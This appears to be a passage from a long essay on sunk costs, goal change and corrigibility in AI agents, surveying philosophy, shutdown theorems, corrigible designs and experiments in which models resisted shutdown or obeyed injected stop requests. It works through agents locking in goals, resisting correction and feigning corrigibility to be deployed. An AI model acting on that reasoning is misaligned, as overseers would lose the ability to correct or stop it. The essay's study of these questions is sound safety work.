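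Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to base a decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. But he also discussed a difficult case, which he credited to Parfit and James Griffin. In one version, Bill is a lifelong atheist who has taken pride in facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. If his past values count for nothing, he should call for one, and many people are uncomfortable with that conclusion.

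The philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks we are uncomfortable because we suspect that Bill is still an atheist at heart and that fear is tempting him to act against his own values. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who finds God while standing in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home. We are much more willing to say that she may call a priest. If Pettigrew is right, Bill's case doesn't show that abandoned values matter, because Bill hasn't abandoned his.

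Pettigrew nevertheless thinks that abandoned values sometimes matter. His example is Blandine, who for years wanted to explore human emotions by playing music in a band. She stayed home to practice and study when she would have liked to see her friends. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now cares most about particle physics. She receives an invitation to join a band and an offer to study physics at university on the same day. She wouldn't have received the university offer without her earlier studying.

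Pettigrew proposes that a person choose by adding up the values of her selves at different times, each with its own weight. Suppose Blandine now values physics at 10 and the band at 8, while her past selves valued physics at 2 and the band at 10. If we leave out her future selves and give her past selves a combined weight of w, the totals are

```
Physics:  10 × (1 − w) +  2 × w  =  10 − 8w
Band:      8 × (1 − w) + 10 × w  =   8 + 2w
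```

She should join the band if w is greater than 1/5. Brandt would set w at 0. Pettigrew argues that she must give her past selves some weight, because she has benefited from their sacrifices. He compares her to Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up painting and country walks to educate her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni is leaning slightly against going. Pettigrew thinks Roshni is obliged to consider what her grandmother wanted, and that this could reasonably change her decision.

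On Pettigrew's view, the obligation grows with the size of the sacrifice, which the textbook rule ignores. But only sacrifices that have benefited the present self count. The $100 that someone spent on an unwanted opera ticket creates no obligation, because the buyer got nothing from it.

Pettigrew also says that an act isn't a sacrifice if the person expects something in return, or would get something in return if things went as she intended. He wants to stop people from using favors to put others in their debt. If Roshni's grandmother educated her so that she would go to university, that was an investment, and Roshni owes her nothing under this principle. If she did it so that Roshni could choose, it was a sacrifice. This restriction greatly limits how the principle applies to unfinished work. People who put years into a project usually do so because they want to see it finished. By Pettigrew's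 test, those years look like an investment, so they don't oblige anyone to finish the project.

In *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Kauppinen distinguishes between having wanted something and having worked for it. If you longed at 11 to ride a rollercoaster on your fiftieth birthday and now dread the idea, he thinks the ride would do you no good. But suppose you gave up trying to publish your poems and a friend now finds a publisher for them. Kauppinen thinks this benefits you in one way, even if you no longer have that aim, because your earlier efforts led to something worthwhile. To claim the same benefit, an agent that once wanted files in Y would need to show that the work was its own and that having the files there was worthwhile.

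### Cooperating with one's past self

Dale Dorsey argues from cooperation instead of sacrifice. Someone who starts knitting a sweater relies on her later selves to recognize her work and continue it. But she is also a later self of the person who started her earlier projects. Dorsey thinks it is "normatively unsavory" for her to expect cooperation from her future selves while giving no weight to the projects of her past ones. He applies this only to long-term projects and thinks we can reasonably favor the present and future for some other goods.

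Kauppinen replies that Dorsey faces a dilemma. If the knitter's past, present and future selves really are distinct, she resembles a woman who expects Ann to help her but won't help Bob. This may be unattractive, but she isn't neglecting her own interests, because Bob's project isn't hers. If the knitter is instead one person throughout, her earlier projects were her own. She can then care about how they turn out for the same reason that she cares about her present ones, without thinking of herself as returning a favor.

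Kauppinen supports the second half of this argument with a point from Julia Nefsky and Sergio Tenenbaum. You can decide to call your grandmother now, or to call her after you finish writing a paragraph. Either way, the same person decides and calls. Nefsky and Tenenbaum think an earlier decision's ability to guide a later act looks puzzling only if we treat the decision and the act as belonging to different people.

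Even if the knitter's selves are distinct, she might still be treating her past selves unfairly. Kauppinen finds this implausible because a self that exists only for an instant can't have duties or be owed them. That answer doesn't obviously cover an AI agent whose work passes between runs that can each last for hours. But a run that converted 70 files could be treated unfairly only if it had interests of its own, and doing the work doesn't show that it had any.

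If the agent is a single continuing self, Kauppinen still thinks it should normally work toward its present goal. Completing a project you have rejected is unlikely to bring you any joy. Also, nobody could carry out anything that takes time unless their intentions ruled out competing plans, and only present intentions can rule them out. So if the old goal Y and the new goal Z are equally worthwhile, the agent should work on Z.

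### Rationality at a single moment

Brian Hedden denies that an agent can be irrational merely because its choices at different times don't fit together. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, calls Hedden's view time-slice rationality. It holds that every fundamental requirement of rationality concerns how an agent should be at a single time. If Blandine's beliefs, values and choice fit together today, she is rational today, even if she valued something different a month ago.

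The main argument for this view is that rationality should guide us, and we can be guided only by what is available to us when we choose. "Buy the winning lottery ticket" is useless advice to someone who doesn't know which ticket will win. The rule "follow the plans you made yesterday" is just as useless if you have forgotten your plans. You could still act on "follow the plans you now believe you made yesterday", but that rule concerns only your current beliefs. Likewise, when an agent resumes a task from a summary, all it has to act on is the information in the summary about its earlier goals.

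On the time-slice view, an agent may still care about its past. If Blandine now wants her years of practice to lead to something, that is one of her present desires, and she can act on it. But if she has no such desire, she isn't irrational for ignoring those years.

Many people find it hard to accept Hedden's view that there are no norms of rationality over time. If you pay me a nickel to swap your banana for my apple, and then another nickel to swap back, you seem to have acted irrationally, although it isn't obvious what was wrong with either swap. Doody tries to explain why there would seem to be such norms even if there weren't any, without trying to settle whether Hedden is right.

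He compares two game shows. In the first, you know that one box contains a beach vacation and another a ski vacation. You put a $50 voucher in one of the boxes and then choose which box to take home. You slightly prefer the beach and think you will probably keep preferring it, so you put the voucher in that box. A moment later you would rather go skiing, so you take the ski vacation without the voucher. In the second show, the boxes contain a cruise and a stay on a ranch. You prefer the ranch, and everyone knows there is a 5-in-6 chance that it is in box B, so you put the voucher there. The ranch turns out to be in box A, so you take that box, which has no voucher in it.

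Each contestant would have been $50 better off putting the voucher in the other box, yet only the first seems irrational. The difference can't be that she broke a plan, because she only predicted that she would want to go to the beach and never resolved to go. Doody explains it by the desire for a flattering story, which he also thinks is behind honoring sunk costs. The first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach vacation, so she acted against that desire when she chose to ski. The second contestant could not have hidden his bad luck. An apparent norm linking two choices may therefore come from a desire that a person has when making one of them.

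Doody notes that the first contestant would no longer seem irrational if a doctor called between rounds to say she was allergic to salt water. A user's new instruction has a similar effect, because anyone can see why the agent stopped converting files to Y. If the agent's final goal changes with no visible cause, the agent will look fickle. That gives it a reason to finish the conversion only if it cares how it looks. And if it finished the conversion to hide the change, it would mislead the user about its new goal.

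### Protecting a goal before it changes

Before the change, though, the agent still wants the files in Y for their own sake. All 100 files will end up in Y if it keeps that goal, and none will if it lets someone replace the goal with Z. So, by its current goal, the agent should refuse the change. If it can't prevent the change, it has a reason to convert the last 30 files quickly and lock the folder, so that it can't undo the work later.

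The agent that only wants to please the user has no reason to resist an instruction to use Z. But it has a reason to resist losing its desire to please her if she would then get less of what she wants. How an agent responds to correction therefore depends on whether people are changing its instructions or its final goal.

Writers on AI safety apply this reasoning to agents in general. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) defends the instrumental convergence thesis that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate goals. One of these is to keep their final goals from changing. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates this with an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. If something prompts it to consider whether preserving ecosystems would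 be a better goal, it will choose the goal that would lead to more paperclips, which is the one it already has.

The same essay describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and threatens to melt down every paperclip in the world unless it adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the threat is real, the paperclip maker can save more paperclips by ceasing to care about them, so its current goal gives it a reason to abandon that goal.

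Using decision theory, Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that instrumental rationality biases an agent toward preserving its basic desires, even if those desires are picked at random. This is a claim about a range of possible agents, so it may be little help in predicting what any particular one will do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes this objection to a related argument by Turner and colleagues about agents avoiding shutdown. What would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of how that agent will behave. The people who train an agent also don't choose its goals at random.

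### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). The argument for goal preservation relies only on means-rationality. They argue that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has.

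An example from an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* involves Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers her some. On Monday night she abandons the goal, and on Tuesday she turns down a piece of cake. She never failed to achieve a goal she had, because on Monday she hadn't yet turned down any cake, and by Tuesday eating cake was no longer her goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal can be rational, since it usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but he denies that abandoning one is irrational.

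An obvious reply is that Ronya makes her mistake on Monday, when she still wants to eat cake the next day. Southan and his coauthors answer that "means-rationality does not prohibit setting oneself up to fail" at a goal one will no longer have when the failure comes. They accept that it is normally irrational to get rid of a means one needs, but they make an exception when that means is the goal itself.

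One critic responds with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, and she doesn't press it. The critic says she is means-irrational at that moment because she neglects something she knows is necessary for achieving her goal, even if she no longer has the goal by the time she fails to achieve it.

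The critic seems to be right. Suppose a dying woman wants her daughter to inherit her house and knows that this won't happen unless she signs a will today. If she doesn't sign, the failure will come when she is dead and has no goals, but she would still be irrational not to sign. Southan and his coauthors could say that their exception doesn't apply to her, because the means she neglects is a will and not a goal. But their reason for the exception is that the agent won't have the goal when the failure comes, and that is also true of her.

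Other critics in the discussion ask which goal the agent uses to evaluate its future. It could judge the whole future by its current goal, or each moment by the goal it will have then. Suppose the agent with 70 files in Y has a third option, which is to adopt the goal of having as many letters as possible in the files, which already contain a million. It would then leave the folder as it is.

| Option | Score by its present goal | Score by the goal it will then have |
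|---|---|---|
| Keep Y | 100 | 100 |
| Switch to Z | 0 | 100 |
| Switch to counting letters | 70 | 1,000,000 |

If the agent uses its present goal, it will keep Y. If it uses whichever goal it will have later, it has no reason to prefer Y to Z but a strong reason to adopt a very easy goal. One commenter points out that Tom Everitt and colleagues have already studied agents that modify themselves for this reason. With either method, the agent still has a preference about whether its goals change.

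Southan denies that his argument requires an agent to ignore its present goal. He suggests that the agent could evaluate the future by that goal but treat failure at it as irrelevant to any future in which it no longer has the goal. Seth Herd, another participant, doubts that such an agent has a goal. Herd thinks you are more or less lying if you tell your boss that your goal is to finish a report but you have no desire to finish it. Southan uses "goal" more broadly, for anything an agent pursues for its own sake, and agrees that this is their real disagreement. He also points out that a person who gives up a goal may become worse off and so make a different kind of mistake, which an AI without well-being couldn't make.

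Another commenter compares AI agents to Gandhi, who cared about not killing people and so would have refused a drug that made him want to kill. The commenter thinks AI agents are likely to care about their goals in this way, and that current AI systems already do, to the extent that they care about anything. Southan finds it plausible that people will build such agents, but he objects to the claim that instrumental rationality alone would make any intelligent agent, however alien, protect its goals. Even if he is right, an agent that wants its files to be in Y next week may try to prevent anyone from changing that goal.

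An agent that cares only about its present step has no motive to preserve its goal. If it wants paperclips, it will be indifferent between two actions that each make ten now, even if one would also make it want cakes from then on. But if it plans even two steps ahead, it will usually prefer to keep its goal, because a new one could lead it to take a second step that is worse by its current goal.

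## Corrigibility: commitment when people want to stop or correct the agent

An agent with a reason to protect its goal also has a reason to resist shutdown, because it can do little for the goal once it is off. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) treats shutdown as a special case of changing an agent's goal, where the new goal is to shut down immediately. People may want to change an agent's goal because they specified it badly, the agent learned something they didn't intend, or they now want something else. A corrigible agent lets them change it, and an agent's attitude to past spending and past plans can make it more or less willing to do so.

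### The shutdown problem

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term "corrigible" in 2015. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists their four requirements for a corrigible agent. It should tolerate or help with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and it should not manipulate or deceive them. It should also tend to repair broken safety measures and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as the system develops. Soares and colleagues showed that agents that maximize expected utility often have an incentive to interfere with their own shutdown button.

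Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, sets a weaker requirement. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to prevent or cause the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that even this is difficult, including for many agents that don't maximize expected utility.

The first theorem connects what an agent wants with what it does. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will press the shutdown button if the agent leaves it alone. The agent can lower that chance to 10% by interfering or raise it to 90% by provoking people. It values staying on at 100 and shutting down at 60.

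```
Leave the button alone:  0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 100 = 80
Prevent the pressing:    0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 100 = 96
Cause the pressing:      0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 100 = 64
```

The agent will interfere with people's attempts to shut it down. If it valued shutting down more than staying on, it would instead provoke people into shutting it down. Thornley's proof doesn't depend on these exact values. It assumes, among other things, that the agent thinks one step ahead, prefers better chances of getting what it prefers, and has no objection to tampering with the button in itself.

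An agent that didn't care whether it shut down would not interfere with the shutdown button, but the second theorem implies that a useful agent will rarely be indifferent. In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between finding 3 facts in a short run and 3 in a long one, it must prefer 4 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. This follows only if the agent's preferences are complete.

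The third theorem shows how patience can lead an agent to resist shutdown. Suppose an agent prefers finding 6, 2 and 5 facts on three successive days to finding 6 and 2 and shutting down on the third. Suppose it is also patient enough to give up one fact on the first day for two more on the third. It then prefers 5, 2 and 7 to 6, 2 and 5, and therefore also to 6, 2 and shutdown. This agent would give up a fact now to keep someone from pressing the shutdown button later. The more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to prevent shutdown, but patience is also part of what makes it useful.

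Thornley assumes throughout that an agent never takes an action when it prefers another available one. A resolute agent doesn't fit this assumption, because it keeps to its plan even when it would prefer to do something else. So a resolution to leave the shutdown button alone could, in principle, make an agent corrigible when its preferences don't.

### How past spending can outweigh a stop request

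Honoring sunk costs makes the problem worse. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose an agent values continuing a task at 10, plus 0.1 for every unit it has already spent, and values complying with a stop request at 15. It prefers to continue when

```
10 + 0.1 × spent > 15,   that is, when spent > 50
```

The agent passes every obedience test its overseers run early in a task, but stops complying once it has spent more than 50. Raising the value of compliance to 20 only raises the threshold to 100, which a long enough task will also exceed.

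An agent that ignores sunk costs can also refuse to stop. Suppose finishing a task is worth 30 and takes 20 units of work, so continuing is worth 10 at the outset. After 6 units of successful work, only 14 remain, so continuing is worth 16 and the agent refuses to stop because of the progress it has made. The two agents differ when work goes badly. If the task has used 60 units and still needs 20, the agent that ignores sunk costs values continuing at 10 and complies with a request to stop, while the agent that honors them values it at 16 and carries on. Overseers are especially likely to want to stop a project like this, which has used three times its budget and is no closer to completion.

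One remedy is to adjust the value of complying so that it always equals the value of continuing. Stuart Armstrong proposed a correcting term of this kind, called utility indifference. It would cancel the effect of sunk costs, but according to Soares and colleagues, it would also lead the agent to act as if shutdown were impossible, so the agent would have no incentive to preserve its ability to shut down safely.

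Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose giving the shutdown instruction lexical priority. Obeying it would come before any amount of success at the task, just as words starting with A come before words starting with B in a dictionary, whatever letters follow. No amount of spending could then outweigh a request to stop. The priority has to depend on what the person has asked for, since an agent that always ranked shutdown first would never do any work. Taken literally, the rule would also make the agent give up any amount of useful work to make disobedience very slightly less likely.

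Experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether existing models behave like the agent in the illustration. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests at different points in recordings of software tasks and gave the recordings to seven language models. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from their trusted operator. In 63,000 tests, they failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one set of tasks, 3.6% on a second and 1.4% on a third. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate on any single set, at 11.7%.

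Some models refused even after confirming the signature. Kimi K3 asked to postpone a shutdown because "the task fix is complete and unsubmitted". That reason concerns what finishing would achieve, so it resembles the refusal based on progress more than the one based on sunk costs. On the first set of tasks, refusals rose from 0.3% near the beginning of the recordings to 1.2% near the end. On the second they peaked around the middle, and on the third they stayed roughly level. Even the rise on the first set doesn't establish a sunk cost effect, because position in a recording doesn't measure how much work a model has done or what it has spent.

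On all three sets, models complied most reliably when told that the team had canceled the task and would not use their changes. Cancellation wastes all the work already done, so an agent that hated waste might resist this request more than the others, while an agent that wanted to deliver a result would no longer have a reason to resist. The requests differed in other ways, but the pattern fits the second kind of agent better.

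### When a resolute agent accepts correction

Resolve can make an agent accept a correction it would otherwise refuse. Suppose being deployed would advance an agent's goal by 100 units, but developers deploy only agents they predict will accept correction. Accepting correction later will reduce that gain by 40 units.

```
Developers predict that the agent will accept correction
├─ the agent accepts:  100 − 40 = 60
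└─ the agent resists:  100
Developers predict that the agent will resist
└─ no deployment:      0
```

Once developers have deployed the agent, resisting correction leaves it 40 better off than accepting it. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will resist. If the developers foresee this too, they won't deploy it, and it gets 0. A resolute agent plans to accept correction, gets deployed and keeps to the plan, for a total of 60. It is in the same position as the person in the toxin puzzle, who can win the million only by really intending to drink the toxin. The plan also passes Gauthier's test, since 60 is better than 0.

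Something like this bargain may be realistic, since Hudson points out that people are probably more willing to cooperate with corrigible agents. But the resolute agent accepts correction only because the developers can tell what it will do. Suppose they have a probability p of detecting an agent that plans to resist, and never wrongly flag one that plans to accept correction. Planning to resist is then worth 100 × (1 − p), and planning to accept is still worth 60. If p is below 0.4, the best plan at the outset is to pretend to be corrigible and resist later, and a resolute agent will carry it out.

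The bigger the correction, the better the developers' predictions must be. If the agent would lose 90 by accepting correction, planning to accept is worth only 10, and the developers must detect more than 90% of would-be resisters. If they intend to undo everything the agent has achieved and more, so that it would lose 120, no prediction is good enough, because the agent would rather not be deployed than accept. The bargain also fails if the agent is already in use and nobody will withdraw its access, because it then has nothing to gain by resolving to accept correction.

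A resolute agent can protect a goal as firmly as it can keep a promise. Suppose an agent plans to fight any correction, expecting that this will deter people from trying. They try anyway, and the agent would now lose 40 units of value by giving in and 60 by fighting. A sophisticated agent would give in, while a resolute agent would fight unless it accepts a limit like Gauthier's on carrying out threats that have failed. So developers who see an agent keep its plans under pressure learn that it is steadfast, but they still need to find out what it has resolved to do.

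### Agents that don't care how long they run

Other designs try to make resistance unattractive when the stop request arrives, so that the agent doesn't have to keep a promise against its own preferences. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, uses preferential gaps for this. His agents have preferences between two trajectories (possible lives of the agent, from start to shutdown) only if both are the same length. The agent in the example would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in a short run, but would have no preference between 4 facts in a short run and any number in a long one. The second theorem doesn't apply to such agents because it assumes complete preferences.

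Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent will maximize expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect the probabilities of different trajectory lengths. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips will make 10 if it shuts down early and 30 if it shuts down late. It can use one paperclip's worth of wire to disable part of the shutdown button, which reduces the chance of an early shutdown from 50% to 10%.

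| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Ordinary expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 30 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 20 |
| Disable part of it | 9 | 29 | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 29 = 27 |

An ordinary maximizer disables part of the button, but Thornley's agent leaves it alone because it compares the options one length at a time and finds that tampering would leave it with one fewer paperclip in each case. The agent doesn't need to have the goals its designers intended for this to work. Thornley presents the proposal as a further safeguard in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it reliably averse to resisting shutdown.

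To train such agents, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, put simple programs in small grids containing coins. In the main example, a run lasted four moves, but the program could add four more by stepping on a particular square. Each program played many rounds in the same grid without being able to tell the rounds apart. For collecting a coin of value c, it received a reward of

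```
0.9^( N − (i − 1)/k ) × c/m
```

Here i is the number of the current round, N is the number of earlier rounds with the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths to choose from, and m is the most the program could collect in a run of the chosen length. If the program chose the long run in round 1, another long run in round 2 would earn about 0.95 times its ordinary score, and a short run about 1.05 times. The program can't remember what it chose, so it can't deliberately alternate. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect as much as possible.

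| Reward used in training | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Discounted for repeated lengths | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Neutrality is 1 when the program chooses the two lengths equally often and 0 when it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins it collects, given the length it chose. The new reward produced almost complete neutrality with only a small loss of usefulness, and training took about as many rounds as with the ordinary reward. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. In grids that weren't used in training, these networks scored 11% or 18% higher on usefulness than networks trained in the ordinary way, depending on the training algorithm.

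Thornley and colleagues address the worry that a program that presses a delay button half the time is unsafe. They reply that real agents rarely choose exactly how long they will run before shutdown. Agents instead choose between actions that change the chances of each length, and an agent that is content to let a coin decide would be foolish to pay someone to bias the coin. They describe their full argument for this step as plausible but somewhat speculative. The argument also assumes that an agent must always give up something to resist shutdown, as the paperclip maker gave up wire when it tampered.

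The design does depend partly on agents sticking to their plans. Thornley expects his agents to do this, so that money pumps give them no reason to fill in their preferential gaps. Trammelling is less of a worry here, because trajectory lengths divide outcomes into separate classes, as Petersen's proof requires.

Past spending should not make Thornley's agent resist shutdown either. The agent has no preference between a longer run and a shorter one, no matter how much its past spending raises the value it places on the longer run. But this protection doesn't extend to every correction. Suppose a user tells an agent to abandon the rewrite of her payment system and repair the old one instead, and both jobs would keep the agent running equally long. The agent can strongly prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, so if it honors sunk costs, it may insist on the rewrite.

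### Goals that accept stop requests

Hudson's construction is meant to cover corrections as well as shutdown. He starts with an agent that can carry out a task worth 10 to its goal and that expects someone to ask it to stop. (The numbers replace his symbols.) The agent gets 10 if it ignores the request and finishes, 9 if it unplugs the off-switch beforehand and finishes, and 0 if it leaves the switch alone and obeys. Ignoring the request is its best choice, and if it couldn't do that, it would unplug the switch.

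Hudson changes the goal in steps. First, he rewards each action immediately with the long-run value that the original goal would predict for it, and makes the agent care only about this immediate reward. The agent no longer gains anything by preserving its goal for later, but the predictions still favor actions that prevent a change. He therefore gives the agent a free option to reject any change, which makes paying to unplug the switch pointless. Next, he bases the reward for every action on what would happen if the agent rejected changes, whether or not it actually does. The agent is now indifferent between rejecting changes and accepting them. Finally, he adds a small bonus for accepting, which is 0.1 in this table:

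| Action | Original goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, ignore the stop request | 10 | 10 |
| Unplug the switch, ignore stop requests | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, obey stop requests | 9 | 9.1 |
| Do the task, obey the stop request | 0 | 10.1 |

The agent starts the task and stops when someone asks. Hudson proves that the construction makes a goal corrigible if the goal doesn't include preventing changes for its own sake. If, roughly, the world also responds to the agent the same way whichever goal it has, the agent performs as well as before until someone requests a change. He tested the method in two grid experiments, one involving shutdown and the other a major change of goal.

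The construction also keeps sunk costs from changing whether the agent obeys. If the original goal added 6 to the value of continuing because the agent had already spent 60, the first and last rows would become 16 and 16.1, and the agent would still obey. A bonus of 0.1 is enough at any level of spending because past spending adds the same amount to both rows.

The construction's weak point is that the agent has no reason to leave the switch working if it can disable it without giving anything up. Hudson therefore says that people need to set up the channel for corrections so that the agent loses something by disrupting it. The construction also depends on the agent accurately predicting what would happen if it rejected a change, a situation that never arises.

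Hudson criticizes Thornley's design for a different reason. An agent that ignores how likely each trajectory length is may give great weight to what would happen in a very unlikely trajectory. He thinks this could badly damage its performance or make it incorrigible after all.

### What a stop request tells the agent

Thorstad doubts that the problem is as difficult as these designs assume. He argues that Thornley's first theorem describes an agent's preferences before anyone has made a request, and that a request can change both its beliefs and its preferences. His dog, for example, prefers eating something disgusting to dropping it, but drops it when asked.

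Suppose an agent thinks that continuing is worth 10, but that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster worth −5,000. Continuing has an expected value of about 5, against 0 for shutting down. If an urgent stop request leads the agent to raise its estimate of the chance of disaster to 1 in 100, the expected value of continuing falls to about −40, and the agent will want to shut down. An agent that respects people's wishes may also dislike disobeying a request, even if it wouldn't otherwise mind touching the shutdown button.

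This works only for an agent that cares about the disaster or the request. Thornley and Hudson both make this objection to earlier proposals in which an agent treats a stop request as evidence about what people want. An agent that cares only about paperclips learns nothing relevant from an operator's alarm about a threat to human beings. Thorstad accepts that his reply requires some concern for people, but he thinks anyone who assumes an agent would care too little to heed an emphatic warning of catastrophe should have to justify that assumption. He disputes the use of the shutdown problem to argue that AI could cause human extinction. He doesn't deny that models resist shutdown in some ordinary tasks.

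Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a series of math problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% in o3 and 0% in GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the behavior in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Thorstad concludes that unclear requests explain much of the resistance. Biyani and colleagues' results suggest that clear requests aren't always enough, since some of their models refused a plain instruction after verifying who had sent it.

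Thorstad also argues that neutrality about trajectory lengths makes an agent give up too much. He imagines a grid in which a program can collect far more coins if it first steps on the square that lengthens its run. A neutral program still chooses the short run half the time, however many coins the long one offers. He compares it to someone who reasons that he will be richer if he doesn't pay his taxes, whether or not he ends up in jail, but overlooks that not paying makes jail more likely. The program similarly ignores its influence on how long it will run.

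Thornley and colleagues' measure of usefulness can't capture this loss, because it counts only the coins available in runs of the chosen length. They chose this measure deliberately, since a program that always extended its run to collect more coins would have the preference they want to remove. Some loss is therefore part of the design. It is worth accepting if agents might otherwise resist shutdown in dangerous ways, but hard to justify if Thorstad is right that most agents would stop when given a good reason.

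### Stopping halfway

An agent may have good reason to object to stopping at a particular moment. Suppose it has moved 600 of 1,000 customer accounts from the old payment system to the new one when the programmer tells it to stop. If it stops at once, both systems will charge some customers. It could move the other 400 accounts in ten minutes, or move the 600 back in two.

The double charges, like the downtime of the website with mixed file formats, are a future harm no matter who moved the accounts. An agent that wants to prevent them should be satisfied with moving the 600 accounts back, even though this throws away all its work, whereas an agent that doesn't want its work wasted will press to move the remaining 400. People can therefore find out which concern an agent has by offering to undo the work. Another clue is whether the delay it requests depends on the state of the accounts or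 on how long it has been working.

Even when stopping partway could cause real harm, the agent has a reason to warn the programmer but not to overrule her. She may know, for example, that someone has stolen the new system's passwords and that every further account the agent moves will make things worse. The agent should pause, explain the danger and let her choose, unless she has already told it what to do in such a case. An agent that could delay any shutdown by pointing to unfinished work would also have an incentive to keep its work in a state that is dangerous to interrupt.

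The best time to raise a doubt about the whole project is before moving the first account, when stopping harms nobody. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of how it wants its model Claude to behave, calls for special caution before destructive actions in autonomous work, because a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point. Claude may disagree with its overseers through legitimate channels and decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not undermine their ability to correct, retrain or shut it down.

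OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models not to adopt self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals of their own. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized the document around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. It kept models' judgment within firm boundaries and subject to human oversight. Under rules like these, an agent has the same duty to accept a stop request however much it has already spent.

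Agents are much more likely to obey a request they can verify than one of unknown origin. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, failures to comply rose from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5 on one set of tasks, and from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen. They also hid false stop requests in files that the models read while working, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. An agent moving customer accounts needs to obey the programmer but ignore instructions that others have inserted into a customer's record.

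## Experiments with language models: sunk costs and changed goals

The best-known evidence that people honor sunk costs is an experiment that the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer describe in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). A university theater charged some season-ticket buyers full price and gave others, chosen at random, a discount. Over the first half of the season, those who had paid full price went to more plays. They had no obvious reason to like theater more, since everyone had come prepared to pay full price. The difference faded in the second half of the season.

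Arkes and Blumer also asked people to imagine that they had bought tickets for two ski trips, one for $100 and one for $50, and then noticed that both were on the same weekend. They couldn't return either ticket, and they expected to enjoy the $50 trip more. Just over half chose the $100 trip.

People honored sunk costs both in the theater experiment, which recorded what they did after spending their own money, and in the ski question, which was about an imaginary purchase. Researchers have tested language models with imaginary purchases and with records of earlier work, and the results differ greatly between the two methods.

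### Written scenarios

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found almost no sunk cost effect in gpt-oss-120B, a downloadable OpenAI model. Bose asked the model whether to continue a project with poor prospects, and mentioned a past investment in only some of the prompts. By Bose's estimate, mentioning the investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. For gpt-oss-120B, the difference was zero in nine of the twelve versions of the test and less than 2 points in the other three, with 160 responses per version.

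The versions differed in whether the prompt announced a sunk cost study, whether the scenario came from a textbook or was new, and whether the prompt gave the model an agreeable personality, a disagreeable one or none. Announcing the sunk cost study made no difference, although it could have led the model to act like a typical human subject. That happened when Bose repeated Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people sometimes go along with a group's obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B never went along with the group until the prompt named Asch's experiment, and then it did so 83% of the time.

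Bose's scenarios made the right answer easy, however, because they stated that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. Suppose a model treats each unit already spent as adding k units to the value of continuing. At node 3 of the firm's tree, where finishing is worth 25, switching is worth 30 and the firm has spent 60, the model would finish when

```
25 + 60k > 30,   that is, when k > 0.083
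```

If the alternative were worth 60, k would have to be more than 0.58. A model with a k of 0.3 would honor the sunk cost in the first case but not in the second. Bose's result is good evidence that gpt-oss-120B doesn't weigh past spending heavily, but the model could still give it a little weight.

Other tests of this kind have produced conflicting results. Bose cites a 2026 study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk cost effects in eight models. But according to *CogBias* (2026), Malberg and colleagues found in 2024 that models recommended continuing failing projects when a prompt mentioned sunk costs, even when stopping had the higher expected value. The two studies used different models and prompts, and either difference could explain the conflict. Pagliaro found that for most biases, the choice of wording added more uncertainty than random variation between responses.

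### Responsibility and pressure

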